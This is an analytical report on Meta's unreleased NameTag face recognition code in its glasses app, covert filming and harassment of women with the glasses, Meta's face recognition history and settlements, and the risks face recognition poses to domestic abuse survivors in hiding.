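Buchodi got the system to recognize a photograph of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who wrote about surveillance as an instrument of power. An ordinary user could not have done this, because the app had no button for it and showed no sign that the system was there. EFF describes what appears to be the same test, in which the researcher connected the phone to a computer in debug mode, a setting for software developers, and added a face to the app's database with a few commands.

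The two accounts differ on what happened after that. According to EFF, the glasses would then detect the face whenever it came into view. In Buchodi's own, more limited account, Buchodi directly invoked the handler, the code that normally runs when a picture arrives, so the test did not show the whole process starting by itself as a wearer walked down the street. Buchodi also saw no faceprints arriving from Meta. If both accounts describe the same test, Buchodi's is safer to rely on.

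The test showed that the parts of the system worked together and produced a correct match. WIRED called the system "technically functional" based on its own analysis and those of two independent experts. But recognizing one photo of one man is almost no evidence of accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require testing the system on many faces, in poor light and at odd angles, and including many people who aren't in the gallery to see how often it wrongly names them. Nobody outside Meta has published such a test of NameTag.

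Nguyen and Ardayfio's system named about a third of the people they tried, but it was searching the open web. Picking out one acquaintance from a gallery of a few hundred is much easier, and NameTag would probably do better at it, so their result is not a useful guide to how well NameTag would work.

### Strangers in the pending folder

WIRED found that the app would crop and index the faces it failed to recognize and store them on the phone for future processing. The app did not need to keep a stranger's faceprint once the search had found no match.

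Meta did not explain what the processing was for. One plausible purpose is to let the wearer name people later. If a new colleague appears in several pictures before the wearer learns her name, the app could attach the name to the faceprint it already has. This would be useful, especially to someone with a poor memory for faces. But the app could not predict which strangers would become colleagues, so it would have to keep the other strangers' faceprints too.

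Phones already contain many pictures of strangers, such as tourists in front of a monument, but those people are hard to find again among thousands of photos. A folder of cropped faces with faceprints is much easier to search. The app could also compare new additions to the wearer's gallery with the pending faces, and so name someone who had walked past weeks earlier. None of the published findings show the app doing this, but it would have stored the data needed to do so.

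How serious this is depends on how long the faces stay in the folder and who can access them. Before publishing, WIRED asked Meta how long the app would keep photos and biometric data of unrecognized people, and whether any of it would be sent back to the company's servers, but Meta declined to answer. In July Bosworth said that the system would store face data on the user's device and encrypt it, according to PCWPlus' *A Meta nagyon szeretne meggyőzni arról, hogy tök oké arcfelismerővel rohangálni*. Encryption would help protect the data if the phone were stolen, but it wouldn't limit the wearer, whose phone has to be able to read the data.

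### The removal and Meta's replies

On June 5, the day after WIRED's report, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition software, the "Person recognized" notice, or the folder for unknown faces. WIRED found only fragments in the new version, including a label in an internal debug menu and a dead link that would have opened a recognized person's profile. Meta did not say why it removed the code or whether it had planned to do so before the story appeared.

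Meta's executives had by then attacked the story. Andy Stone, now the company's vice president of communications, wrote on X that Meta could hardly answer questions about how the feature would work when "the feature doesn't exist". Bosworth called the report "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". WIRED had described the system as unreleased in the first full sentence of its report, and Meta did not tell the magazine what was misleading about the report. The executives would have had better grounds to complain about EFF, which wrote that Meta had "deployed facial recognition code to millions of their always-on surveillance glasses". The code was in the phone app, and the glasses' camera does not record all the time.

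In a calmer answer on June 8, Stone told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory and that "no final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything".

Stone was right that no customer could use NameTag. His argument that Meta could not describe it became harder to defend on July 8, when Bosworth explained on Nicholas Thompson's podcast whom the glasses would recognize and said he thought it "would be a great feature". Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels told WIRED in an email that there was no contradiction because Bosworth had said "would", a word Daniels bolded and underlined.

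In that interview, Bosworth based his case for the feature on people who need help recognizing others. He mentioned blind users and a group for veterans with traumatic brain injuries, some of whom struggle with memory. According to Hutchinson, he said that knowing who they were talking to, and how they knew the person, was among their most frequent requests. Such users would need only a gallery of people they already know, so the app wouldn't have to keep the faces of passers-by, except perhaps for long enough to add a new acquaintance.

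Quintin and Alajaji wrote that removing the code did not mean Meta had permanently changed its mind, since the company would not say whether it planned to bring NameTag back. They also noted that Meta had refused to say what it did with any data it may have collected in internal tests. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told WIRED that the removal did not undo the original decision to ship the code.

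Little has changed since July. In September, Bosworth blamed a small number of bad actors for the tone of the debate about the glasses (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera*). A few days later, at its Connect event, Meta announced its first glasses without a camera. They cost $349, and the third-generation camera glasses cost $449 (*Meta Connect 2026*, 2026). The camera-free model cannot film or recognize anyone, but it won't help bystanders as long as most wearers keep buying the camera glasses. *Everything announced at Meta Connect 2026* (Holt, 2026) also lists VR glasses and new aviator-style frames among its top announcements.

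Meta has also applied for a patent on glasses that identify the people around the wearer and record automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses that identify people*. Companies patent many things they never sell, so this is weak evidence that Meta plans to sell such glasses. As of early December 2026, Meta appears to have neither released nor abandoned NameTag.

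### Facebook's face recognition and what it cost

The coalition's distrust of Meta is much older than NameTag. In December 2010 Facebook, now Meta, introduced Tag Suggestions. Users could already tag photos by marking faces with their friends' names. Facebook's software used the tagged photos to compute a faceprint for each person. When a user uploaded a new photo, the software compared the faces in it with the faceprints of the user's friends and suggested whom to tag. Facebook turned the feature on by default, but switched it off in the European Union in 2012 under pressure from the Irish data protection authority.

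Facebook's Tag Suggestions resembled the version of NameTag that would recognize only the wearer's connections. It named only a user's friends, so the user could not identify a stranger from a photo. Facebook still had to compute faceprints for huge numbers of people, and did so without asking them first. Illinois users sued in 2015 under a state law that requires written consent before a company collects such data.

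Facebook ended the suggestions in 2019, as Fortune (2021) recounts, and from then on used face recognition only for people who turned it on. In January 2020 it agreed to pay the Illinois users $550 million, which it raised to $650 million after the judge questioned whether the first sum was enough. (WIRED writes that Facebook dropped the feature after a $650 million settlement with the state of Illinois. The settlement was with users, and it came later, though the lawsuit was already four years old when the suggestions ended.)

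Texas's attorney general sued Meta in 2022 under the state's biometric law, accusing the company of collecting Texans' face data for years without informed consent. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion over five years but did not admit wrongdoing.

The $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019 is a weaker precedent, because most of the case was about how Facebook shared users' personal information with other companies. The FTC also alleged that Facebook's 2018 data policy implied users would have to turn face recognition on, when it was already on for tens of millions of people with Tag Suggestions. The FTC's order required the company to give clear notice of how it uses face recognition, and to get users' express consent before using it in ways that materially exceed what it has told them. These requirements protect people who have accounts but do little for a passer-by who has never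 used a Meta product.

When Pesenti announced the shutdown of Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, about 640 million people had it turned on. He acknowledged that Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people in the photos. A professor of technology ethics at Notre Dame told Fortune that the decision showed the power of regulatory pressure. Ari Waldman, a law professor at Northeastern, called it "Facebook misdirection", since the company was keeping its algorithmic tools for later use (Northeastern University's *Facebook claims to shutdown its facial recognition system*).

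Waldman's reading has held up better than the idea that Facebook made a clean break. Deleting more than a billion faceprints mattered, because nobody can steal or misuse deleted data. But Facebook kept its users' photos and could compute new faceprints from them at any time. NameTag would have needed new ones anyway, because Meta had licensed new software and one model's faceprints are generally useless to another.

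Meta brought face recognition back to its social networks in October 2024 to fight scammers (Fortune's *Meta is reviving facial recognition for Facebook and Instagram* (2024)). Work on NameTag began a few months later. By the Times's account, Meta loosened its internal privacy reviews in January 2025, so it developed NameTag under the looser process. It's not publicly known what review NameTag went through or what the reviewers concluded, but the Reality Labs memo of May 2025 mentioned safety and privacy risks.

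Quintin and Alajaji write that Meta stopped using face recognition only after it faced the legal and financial consequences. The timing is consistent with this, since Meta shut the system down eight months after the Illinois settlement became final. But the timing doesn't prove the motive, and Pesenti gave other reasons. Still, Meta paid $2 billion over faceprints and then built a new system for making them, so it cannot expect its critics to rely on its judgment alone.

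### Whom the glasses would name

The signatories wrote their letter before WIRED's report, and the code supports two of their claims better than the letter's footnotes do. They had warned that Meta was close to releasing face recognition, citing a newspaper story about its plans. When Meta told the Times in February that it was "still thinking through options", NameTag code had been in the app for weeks. The statement may have been true, since developers often ship features switched off so that employees can test them, and some are never released. But Meta had a working system in an app that every wearer uses, and it could have launched soon after deciding to.

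The pending folder strengthens the signatories' argument that Meta could not get meaningful consent from everyone affected. With the code WIRED found, the wearer's phone would have stored, perhaps for a long time, a picture and a faceprint of a person who had never agreed to anything.

Their largest claim was that wearers could "surveil and profile every person they encounter". The code doesn't show whether this is true, because it doesn't identify whose faceprints Meta would have put in the gallery. In July Bosworth gave the narrowest answer so far, saying that NameTag would recognize "somebody you met in person with your glasses on who introduced themselves", or someone the wearer had told the glasses to remember. The Times had described two different options, recognizing the wearer's connections and recognizing people with public accounts. Bosworth's gallery would contain enrolled contacts,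 whose faces the wearer had added on purpose. These people would not need a Meta account, and they might not know they were in the gallery.

The code fits that description only in part. WIRED found that Meta had configured the gallery on the phone to receive updates from its servers. A gallery of people the wearer had met would not need these updates for recognition, though Meta might want a way to restore the gallery when the wearer buys a new phone. The updates would be essential if the gallery contained connections or public accounts, because Meta has those people's photos and the wearer's phone does not. The leftover link to a recognized person's profile might have led to an Instagram page or to a contact card that the wearer had filled in. Meta declined to tell WIRED whether it had already created the database of face profiles. Buchodi saw nothing arrive, but Meta had not switched the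 feature on, so there may have been nothing to send.

Meta's assurance about a central database leaves the question open. In July Daniels said that the feature was distinct from connecting the glasses to "a central database of people in the world", which Meta was not building. That can be true even if every phone has its own gallery and Meta fills it. A separate gallery on each phone has privacy advantages, because Meta would not receive a query each time a wearer looked at someone, and a thief who broke into one phone would get only one gallery. It may also help the company under state biometric laws. But it makes no difference to someone whose faceprint is in the gallery whether the matching happens on a phone or in a data center.

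The phone's storage doesn't keep the gallery small either. If each of the 2,048 numbers takes up four bytes, a common format, a faceprint needs about eight kilobytes. Faceprints for a thousand acquaintances would take up about eight megabytes, roughly the size of two or three photos. Faceprints for a hundred thousand people, the population of a small city, would take up about 800 megabytes, less than many games. A larger gallery would produce more false matches, and Meta might have to raise the threshold to compensate. Otherwise, Meta could leave the code on the phone much as it was and extend recognition from friends to strangers by sending a longer list of faceprints.

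## Women filmed covertly, harassed and asked to pay

Men who film women with Meta's glasses have so far done so without face recognition. Typically, a man walks up to a woman he doesn't know, tries a chat-up line, records her reaction from eye level and posts the video. Many are pickup artists, who claim to teach other men how to approach women, and their followers watch the videos for lessons and entertainment. The coalition's letter cites a CNN report on such videos. Other reports describe what happened to the women afterwards, and they show more clearly what a harasser can do with a name or a phone number.

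### Dilara's phone number

In January 2026 the BBC reported that a man had secretly filmed a woman named Dilara with smart glasses. The video, which had 1.3 million views, showed her phone number. Strangers harassed her for weeks, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women*, which recounts the BBC's report. She was "bombarded" with calls, and one caller asked whether she knew how stupid she was and whether she regretted it. Men came to her workplace, repeated lines from the video and demanded her social media details.

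The man who filmed Dilara didn't have to do any of this himself. If only one in ten thousand of the video's 1.3 million views had led to a call, she would have received 130 calls.

Other women learned about their videos by luck. Toluwa Omitowoju found out when friends and people she had not talked to in years sent her a video that a man had secretly filmed of her with Meta glasses. It had "probably over 200,000 views" across all platforms, she said in CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*. KVIA, a Texas television station, published the account of another woman, who grew suspicious while telling her sister about a man she had met. He stopped replying when she asked whether he had recorded her. She found his social media accounts and asked him not to post any video of her, but the next morning the video was online, and it reached almost 20 million views.

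### A price for removal

The BBC also reported on a woman it called Alice, who was trying to get a video of herself removed. The man who had filmed it told her that removing it was a "paid service".

It can be hard to say whether this is blackmail. In England and Wales, blackmail is an unwarranted demand "with menaces", made for gain or to cause someone a loss. Courts treat threats of violence, or of anything else unpleasant enough to sway an ordinary person, as menaces. Threatening to post a video unless the woman pays easily fits this definition. If the man has already posted it, he can argue that he is threatening nothing new and is only charging for his time. But the video does more harm the longer it stays up, and the woman pays only to stop that harm. The law also excuses someone who honestly believed that he had reasonable grounds for the demand and that the threat was a proper way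 to enforce it, though few people would believe that about a video they had filmed in secret.

Alice's experience can't show how common such demands are, and women who have paid may prefer not to talk about it.

### Massage parlors, schools and police cases

Some videos can endanger the women in them as well as invade their privacy. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Meta's Ray-Ban Glasses Users Film and Harass Massage Parlor Workers* described Instagram videos in which men wearing the glasses walked into massage parlors across the United States and asked the workers for sex. The accounts that posted them had hundreds of thousands of followers, and the videos had millions of views. Some of the women laughed or sent the men away, and some didn't understand the question. A few discussed specific sex acts and prices. Selling sex is a crime in nearly all of the United States, so those women may have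 incriminated themselves without knowing they were being recorded. Experts told 404 Media that the videos put the workers' lives at risk.

A Meta spokesperson responded to the site's questions by asking, "Curious, would this have been a story had they used the new iPhone?" It probably would have been if the men had managed to film so many workers with a phone, but a phone is easier to notice. Thorin Klosowski of EFF says in *Instagram cracks down on growing ‘pervert glasses’ problem with Meta Ray-Bans* (Sataua, 2026) that people could usually tell when someone was taking a picture because they saw a phone or a camera in the air.

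The Washington Post article in the letter's footnotes reported that girls at school were frightened of classmates who wore the glasses. Digital Trends described boys at American middle and high schools who filmed classmates, teachers and other staff in hallways, cafeterias and classrooms. Posts on TikTok and Instagram showed that the boys mostly targeted girls. They followed girls who had asked to be left alone and mocked how they looked. ChannelNews' *Meta Smart Glasses Spark School Bullying and Privacy Concerns* reported that public schools in Polk County, Florida, banned students from using smart glasses during school.

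Police have begun to treat some covert filming as a crime. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026), an article on an activist site, lists cases in five countries. Spanish police made arrests in Barcelona and Girona in 2025. In July 2026 police in Seoul opened an investigation, and police in Hyogo, Japan, arrested a man who described himself as a teacher. In August police in Boston charged a man over the filming of children changing at a public pond. In September the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime division confirmed that it was investigating several men who had approached women in the street and posted the videos on TikTok. Its investigators tested the glasses to work out which offences might apply. The division is considering invasion of privacy (which carries up to two years in prison in France), sexual harassment, and sexual assault where the men touched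 the women.

By late September, the French child protection helpline e-Enfance had received about 30 reports from women filmed with smart glasses. That is a small number compared with the millions of glasses Meta has sold, but women who never notice the camera or see the video cannot report being filmed.

### The University of Sydney's study

Joanne Gray, Milica Stilinovic, Ben Egliston and Marcus Carter of the University of Sydney studied 350 public Instagram videos posted between September 2023 and March 2026. They published the study as a preprint, *Harm Through the '#RizzCam'* ("rizz" is slang for charm), in August 2026. They found the videos by searching for hashtags and keywords that pickup artists use. Each video showed someone approaching a woman in a public or semi-public place when she had given no sign of wanting to talk.

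The researchers classified what happened in the videos and read the comments below them. Many of the men kept going after the woman had refused or looked uncomfortable. About 60 percent of the interactions in the covert videos shot from the man's point of view counted as potential harassment, according to the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026). Fortune (2026) applied that figure to all the videos, which overstates the finding. The men filmed some of the women at work, at the gym or in swimwear at the beach.

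Publishing the videos did further harm. Viewers left abusive comments on about 43 percent of them, or roughly 150 videos, and some revealed personal details about the woman filmed. Others called a woman rude for turning a man down, or said she should "at least acknowledge" him. The account holders had left comments open on 93.3 percent of the posts.

The researchers also found that the more covert the filming, the worse the harassment. They take this as a sign that hidden cameras make the behavior worse. They may be right, since a woman who can see a camera may walk away sooner, and a man may behave better when everyone knows he is recording. But a man who already intends to harass women also has more reason to hide his camera, and the videos don't show which explanation is correct.

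The study also cannot show what share of wearers do this, because the researchers searched specifically for pickup videos. That was the right way to learn what such videos contain, but the 60 percent figure does not account for people who use their glasses to film their children or ask for directions. The researchers also kept videos that looked staged or comic, because they often could not tell what the makers had intended and reasoned that staged videos can also make the behavior seem normal. This is sensible for studying what Instagram users see, but it means that some of the "harassed" women may have been acting.

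A sample of published videos also leaves out footage that men kept to themselves, sent to friends or used to threaten someone. A blackmailer who has been paid has no reason to post the video. The study therefore covers harassment for an audience much better than stalking or extortion, and the videos can't show what happened to the women afterwards.

### What a name would add

In a March letter to Zuckerberg, three senators warned that the glasses could "instantly link those faces to names, workplaces, or personal profiles" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The men in the videos had to ask the women for such information or leave viewers to find it. They often ask for a phone number or an Instagram handle. Stilinovic said that Andrew Tate, an influencer with a large following among pickup artists, often recommends asking for the handle because it seems less pushy.

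A woman can refuse to give her number or invent one. Face recognition would take that choice away from her. If Meta built the version of NameTag that covers public accounts, the glasses might show the man her Instagram account without his having to ask for it.

Bosworth's narrower version would tell the man less about a woman, because he wouldn't learn her name if she refused to introduce herself. But he might still save her face, and the glasses could then point her out if she passed him again a month later.

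The table sets out the steps of stalking and extortion, assuming that the glasses can name a stranger.

| Step | Without recognition | With recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Film the woman | The glasses' camera is enough | No change |
| Learn who she is | Ask her, search with a picture of her face, or wait for viewers to identify her | The glasses supply the name, and she may never know |
| Find her home, workplace or relatives | Search for the name | The same search, but it can start at once |
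| Follow, call or visit her | Takes time and some risk | No change |
| Threaten her with the video | Hard to reach her unless she gets in touch | Can contact her first and threaten to show people she knows |
| Collect the money | She has to pay, and the payment may be traceable | No change |

Face recognition would help a stalker most in learning a woman's name, partly because he wouldn't have to speak to her. A woman whom a stranger has pestered for her number at least knows that he is interested in her, and she can tell a friend or take a different way home. She would have no such warning if he had used the glasses to learn her name from across a train carriage.

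The man filming, or any of his viewers, could already upload a frame from his video to a face search engine, so recognition in the glasses would mainly save him that work. Pickup artists might not use it much at first, since their audience comes to watch the approach and they would have to talk to the women anyway.

At present, a man who has filmed a stranger and wants money from her may have to wait for her to find the video and complain. If face recognition gave him her name, he could write to her first and mention her employer or her husband. How frightening that is depends on the footage. Few people would pay much to hide an awkward chat outside a café, but a massage parlor worker filmed discussing prices might pay a great deal. She may also use a different name at work, in which case recognition could reveal her real one. Recognition would fail if the photos the system searches included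 none of her.

Face recognition helps a harasser less when he already knows the victim. Boys at school know their classmates' names, and an abusive former partner knows the victim's name but has difficulty finding out where she lives now. All of this is inference, because none of the men in these reports is known to have used face recognition. The reports show only that some of them would have had a use for it.

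### Instagram's removals and the recording light

Meta owns Instagram, where many of the videos appear, so it has more power over them than most camera makers do. In July 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said the platform would take down videos that harass people, including "pickup line kind of videos". Meta says it has since removed thousands of posts. It blocked the hashtags "rizz" and "cold approach", which viewers used to find the videos, and deactivated two pickup artists' accounts with more than a million followers each.

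About a month later, Business Insider found dozens of the videos still on Instagram (Reeves, 2026, *A Month After the Crackdown*). Meta removed several only after the publication pointed them out. At about the same time, 404 Media found "pages and pages" of them. Deactivating the two big accounts probably helped, because a new account starts without their followers. Blocking hashtags is easier to get around, since posters can invent new ones. Nobody outside Meta can measure the overall effect, because the company has not said how many such videos it hosts. It also did not directly answer Business Insider's questions about which videos it allows.

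That line is hard to draw. A moderator can recognize nudity or an explicit threat, but a pickup video often looks like an ordinary conversation, and the violation is that the woman didn't know she was being filmed. The Sydney researchers call this "borderline" harassment and expect platforms' existing rules to miss much of it.

Some owners of Meta's glasses had disabled the recording light, and a few businesses offered to do it for them. In July, Meta announced an update that shuts off the camera if the glasses detect tampering. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as an update to the second-generation glasses. The update also disabled the camera in pairs that owners had already altered. Since August, the camera has also stopped recording if the wearer covers the light partway through.

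Meta said the changes were "already having a deterrent effect" because companies that sold tampering services had shut down, according to CBS News' *Meta says AI glasses fix stops users from secretly recording others*. The claim is Meta's own, but it is plausible, since nobody would pay for an alteration that stops the camera from working.

The trouble is that many of the men never needed to touch the light. Reeves argues that pickup artists have no reason to cover it, because it is about the size of a grain of rice and a woman talking to a stranger looks at his face, not his frames. Kashif Hoda, whom the Harvard students filmed, didn't notice it either. The update therefore closes off one kind of covert filming and leaves the commoner kind alone. Meta kept the same small light on the third-generation glasses it launched in September, so the new model doesn't fix this either. (Whether a better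 light could suffice is a separate matter.)

The audio-only glasses that Meta announced at the same event suit people who want the assistant and speakers without making people nearby nervous. They would be a poor substitute for blind wearers who need a camera to get descriptions of their surroundings. Reeves mentions a program giving 15,000 pairs of camera glasses to blind and visually impaired adults in Ireland. A man who wants to film women will still buy glasses with a camera.

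Fortune reports that Yves Jeanrenaud, a professor, built a free app that alerts users to smart glasses nearby. In July, Monopoly Events, a British company that runs fan conventions, banned camera glasses from its events after guests and visitors complained, but nobody can enforce such a ban on a street.

### The senators' letter of October 29

Senators Wyden and Markey were not satisfied with these measures. In a letter to Zuckerberg dated October 29, 2026, they called the glasses "tailor-made" for intruding on wearers and everyone nearby. They wrote that Meta had identified the risks to bystanders and vulnerable groups before it launched its first glasses in 2021. The letter cites the massage parlor investigation, according to *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, 2026).

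The senators gave particular attention to workers who view the footage as part of their jobs. In March, two Swedish news outlets reported that data labelers in Kenya, who describe and sort images for AI training, had been viewing uncensored footage from the glasses, some of it sexual or violent. Meta ended its contract with the labelers' employer less than two months later. More than 70 people have sued Meta, claiming it exposed their intimate images and videos to such workers.

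Meta says photos and videos stay on the wearer's device unless the wearer shares them. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Mark's Pervert Glasses*, the company says it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and that it filters the material to protect privacy. The plaintiffs say they often didn't know the glasses had captured those moments. Even when a wearer shared a video on purpose, the other people in it had not agreed to anything. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) in March that privacy laws protect wearers and their control over their own data, and were never designed for the people in front of the camera.

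Wyden and Markey can accept a person looking at an image to provide a service that the individual in the picture knowingly requested. They object to showing strangers' intimate moments to contractors to train AI. They also object to keeping the images for that purpose, because the longer Meta keeps them, the more chances there are for someone to leak or misuse them.

The senators asked Meta what safeguards it has against people capturing or disclosing intimate images without consent, and whether it had specifically assessed the glasses' potential for voyeurism. They also asked what imagery Meta uses to train its AI and whether people can have their biometric and other data deleted. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, reports that they also asked whether Meta had examined the risks to human rights and tested the product's safety before releasing it.

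The question about deletion matters most for face recognition. A right to have a faceprint deleted would be little use to a woman who didn't know that a stranger's glasses had made one. Under the system WIRED found, her faceprint could have been on his phone, where she couldn't access it. Meta should find the question about voyeurism easiest to answer, since it only has to say whether it carried out such an assessment.

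The senators gave Meta until November 25 to reply. As of early December, Meta does not appear to have replied publicly, and the senators have not announced receiving a reply.

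## Survivors of domestic abuse who are hiding from an abuser

Unlike a stranger, a violent former husband already knows a woman's name, face and date of birth, and where her mother lives. If she has gone into hiding, he does not know her new address, her workplace, the name she may have adopted or the people she now spends time with. Any one of these may lead him to the others, so face recognition would endanger her if it revealed even one.

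A fact sheet filed with the North Dakota Legislature (2023) cites an older study, which found that 85 percent of attempted killings of women by current or former partners followed stalking within the previous year. This doesn't mean that most stalkers attempt murder, but it helps explain why survivors and shelters work so hard to keep their addresses secret.

### Who might recognize her, and whom he might recognize

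Face recognition would help an abuser least if he met the survivor by chance, because he could recognize a woman he had lived with and follow her home without the glasses. They might help him if he would otherwise have missed her in a crowded station, or if she had changed her hair and lost weight. They might also show him her new name if she had a public account under it and Meta built the version of NameTag that covers such accounts. Even Bosworth's narrow version might have her in its gallery, because the abuser could have told the glasses to remember her while they still lived together.

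An acquaintance's glasses are a bigger worry than the abuser's own, because the abuser can be in only one place but has friends, cousins and colleagues who met the survivor when the two were a couple. One of them might pass her in a supermarket two towns away and not notice. With face recognition, the glasses could identify her to the acquaintance, and the phone might keep a picture with the time and place. The acquaintance could then mention it to the abuser without meaning any harm.

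A friends-only version of NameTag would keep strangers from identifying a survivor, but glasses worn by people she knew before she left could still recognize her. If NameTag matched faces against the wearer's Meta connections, she might be able to remove hers by blocking those people, though Meta has not said so. She could not remove a faceprint that a wearer had saved on his own phone.

The chance that a survivor passes someone who wears the glasses and also knows her abuser depends on how many people wear them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 people know both the survivor and the abuser, and 2% of them wear the glasses. That makes three wearers, and if she has moved to another city, she may never pass any of them. If 20% wore the glasses, there would be 30. The cameras would also have to be running. Wearers control this on today's glasses, but they would not on Meta's "super sensing"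 glasses.

Face recognition could help an abuser most by identifying the people around a survivor, because he doesn't know their names. He might see her at a court hearing with a new partner or a shelter worker, or see their child with a teacher. These people have less reason to hide than she does. The partner may have a public Instagram account and an address on a people-search site, and the teacher's name may be on a school's staff page. Shelters often keep their locations secret, but an abuser who identified a shelter worker could find out where she lives and follow her to work.

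To identify the new partner with the glasses, the abuser would need a gallery that included strangers, so Bosworth's version would not help unless the partner had introduced himself. A face search engine would serve the same purpose, but the abuser might have to raise a phone in a courthouse corridor to take the picture.

### What a substitute address protects

Most US states run an address confidentiality program for people in hiding. Washington State set up the first in 1991. Rules vary, but a survivor typically applies when she has moved, or is about to move, to a place the abuser doesn't know about. The program gives her a substitute address, often a post office box, and forwards her mail. State and local agencies generally have to accept the substitute for things like her driver's license and her child's school enrollment. This keeps her real address out of many of the records that people-search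 sites collect. Private businesses often don't have to accept the substitute, so the real address she gives a delivery company can still leak.

These programs break the link between a survivor's name and her address, but face recognition could still show an abuser where she has been. If he learns that she was at a certain bus stop at ten past eight on two weekday mornings, he can wait there without knowing where she lives. A new name also protects her less if software can match her face in his old photos to an account under that name.

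The substitute address would still help, because an abuser who learned a survivor's new name and looked it up on a people-search site should find only the post office box, or nothing. The program protects her less if he can identify the people around her. Many programs let members of her household enroll, but a new boyfriend who lives elsewhere probably won't have a substitute address, and she may spend half the week at his home.

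### What domestic violence organizations have said

The letter's footnote on abusers cites The Independent's *Meta’s plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses*, a February 2026 article in which two British charities responded to the Times story. Emma Pickering, who leads Refuge's team on technology-facilitated abuse, called the plan a "direct and serious risk" and said that instant identification could put survivors "in harm's way by enabling abusers to locate and track them". Isabelle Younane of Women's Aid said companies should design products for safety from the start. Both charities were predicting the effects of a feature nobody could yet use, but they based their predictions on long experience of what abusers do with other products.

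Refuge had recently warned about wearables already on sale. Its staff were seeing abusers use glasses to record survivors secretly, and they knew of cases in which abusers had misused smartwatches and health-tracking rings to track a survivor's location or access her fertility data. The charity did not say how many of its cases involved glasses.

Jane Doe Inc. and the New York State Coalition Against Domestic Violence both signed the April letter. They do not appear to have published their own statements on the glasses, so the letter is the only known statement of their position. Chayn, which makes online resources for survivors, and the Joyful Heart Foundation, which supports survivors, signed the March letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America. Two people also signed the March letter in their own names as survivors. The National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) signed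 neither letter. In *For Technologists*, its general advice to designers, NNEDV argues that survivors "are not a niche population" but a large share of any product's users.

UltraViolet, which signed the April letter and helped lead the March one, describes an abusive former partner who spots a survivor in public and uses the glasses to learn where she lives and works. It also describes someone being identified at a domestic violence shelter. Both scenarios are hypothetical, although UltraViolet calls them "real-world examples".

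Recognition might also protect some survivors. A blind woman can't see her former partner come into a room, and glasses with his face in their gallery could warn her. None of these organizations discusses that use. Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the Commons in November that the Royal National Institute of Blind People saw great benefits in the technology but did not want to become "a fig leaf for Meta", according to the official record, Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026). She was speaking about covert filming, not recognition.

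### How many people are stalked by partners

The latest US figures on stalking by partners come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a current or former partner had stalked 12.2 percent of women and 4.2 percent of men at some point in their lives, and 2.4 percent of women and 1.4 percent of men in the 12 months before the survey. People counted as stalked if the same partner had used harassing or threatening tactics against them more than once and they had felt fearful, threatened or concerned for someone's safety.

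The same survey estimates that 22.5 percent of women and 9.7 percent of men have been stalked in their lifetime, by a partner or anyone else, according to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (2025). NNEDV gives higher figures, one in three women and one in six men. The CDC changed its methods and warns against comparing the new results with older ones, so the difference doesn't show that stalking has declined.

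The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from its 2019 crime survey that 3.4 million people aged 16 or older were stalked in a year (Office on Violence Against Women, 2022). It defined stalking as repeated unwanted contact or behavior that either caused fear or substantial distress or would have made a reasonable person afraid. A current or former partner was responsible in 25 percent of cases and a stranger in 18 percent.

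The two surveys' figures for partners differ widely. The crime survey's figures imply about 850,000 people (a quarter of 3.4 million), while the CDC's imply almost five million adults. The surveys took place about four years apart and used different questions, and people may not mention an ex-husband's behavior in a survey about crime. The CDC's higher figure is also uncertain, because only 16.5 percent of the people it selected responded. Neither survey shows how many survivors are in hiding, and the CDC's left out people without housing or in institutions, so it may have missed some of those in shelters.

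Refuge's technology team received 829 referrals in 2025, up from 512 in 2024, and referrals of survivors under 30 rose by 24 percent. These figures measure demand for Refuge's help, and part of the increase may be due to more people knowing about the team.

### Phones, trackers and shared accounts

Abusers already have cheaper ways to find a survivor than face recognition, which is a good reason to doubt that the glasses would change much. An abuser may know the survivor's passwords, share a phone plan with her or hide a tracker in her car. Finklea's briefing for Congress, *Stalking Concerns Raised by Bluetooth Tracking Technologies*, explains how a small device sold for finding lost keys can reveal a person's location in real time.

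Vincent Storme, a Chicago man, used ordinary tools of this kind. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, he harassed six women after they ended relationships with him. He searched one woman's phone without her knowledge, published a semi-nude photo of her, and created a website and social media accounts in her name, none of which required face recognition. A court sentenced him to four years in prison.

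The table compares such methods using the 2019 survey. It shows the share of all 3.4 million victims who reported each one, and many victims reported several.

| What the stalker did | Victims | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|
| Made unwanted calls or sent texts | 1,802,000 | 53% |
| Followed or watched the victim | 1,344,000 | 39% |
| Pressed friends or family for information | 955,000 | 28% |
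| Monitored the victim on social media | 874,000 | 26% |
| Spied with cameras, listening devices or software | 610,000 | 18% |
| Tracked the victim with a device or app | 394,000 | 12% |

The objection is right about phones, which stalkers used against more than half of the victims, but it is weaker on how stalkers find people. More than twice as many victims reported that the stalker had pressed friends or family for information as reported electronic tracking. Electronic tracking is probably more common than the table shows, because some victims never find the tracker and the survey predates Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in 2021. Even so, many stalkers seek information from people who know the victim, and face recognition in an acquaintance's glasses would give those people more to tell.

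The figures also cover everyone who was stalked, including people whose stalker knew where they lived. A survivor in hiding may have changed her number, left her devices behind and closed her accounts, which makes the usual stalking tools less effective and a chance sighting more useful to her abuser.

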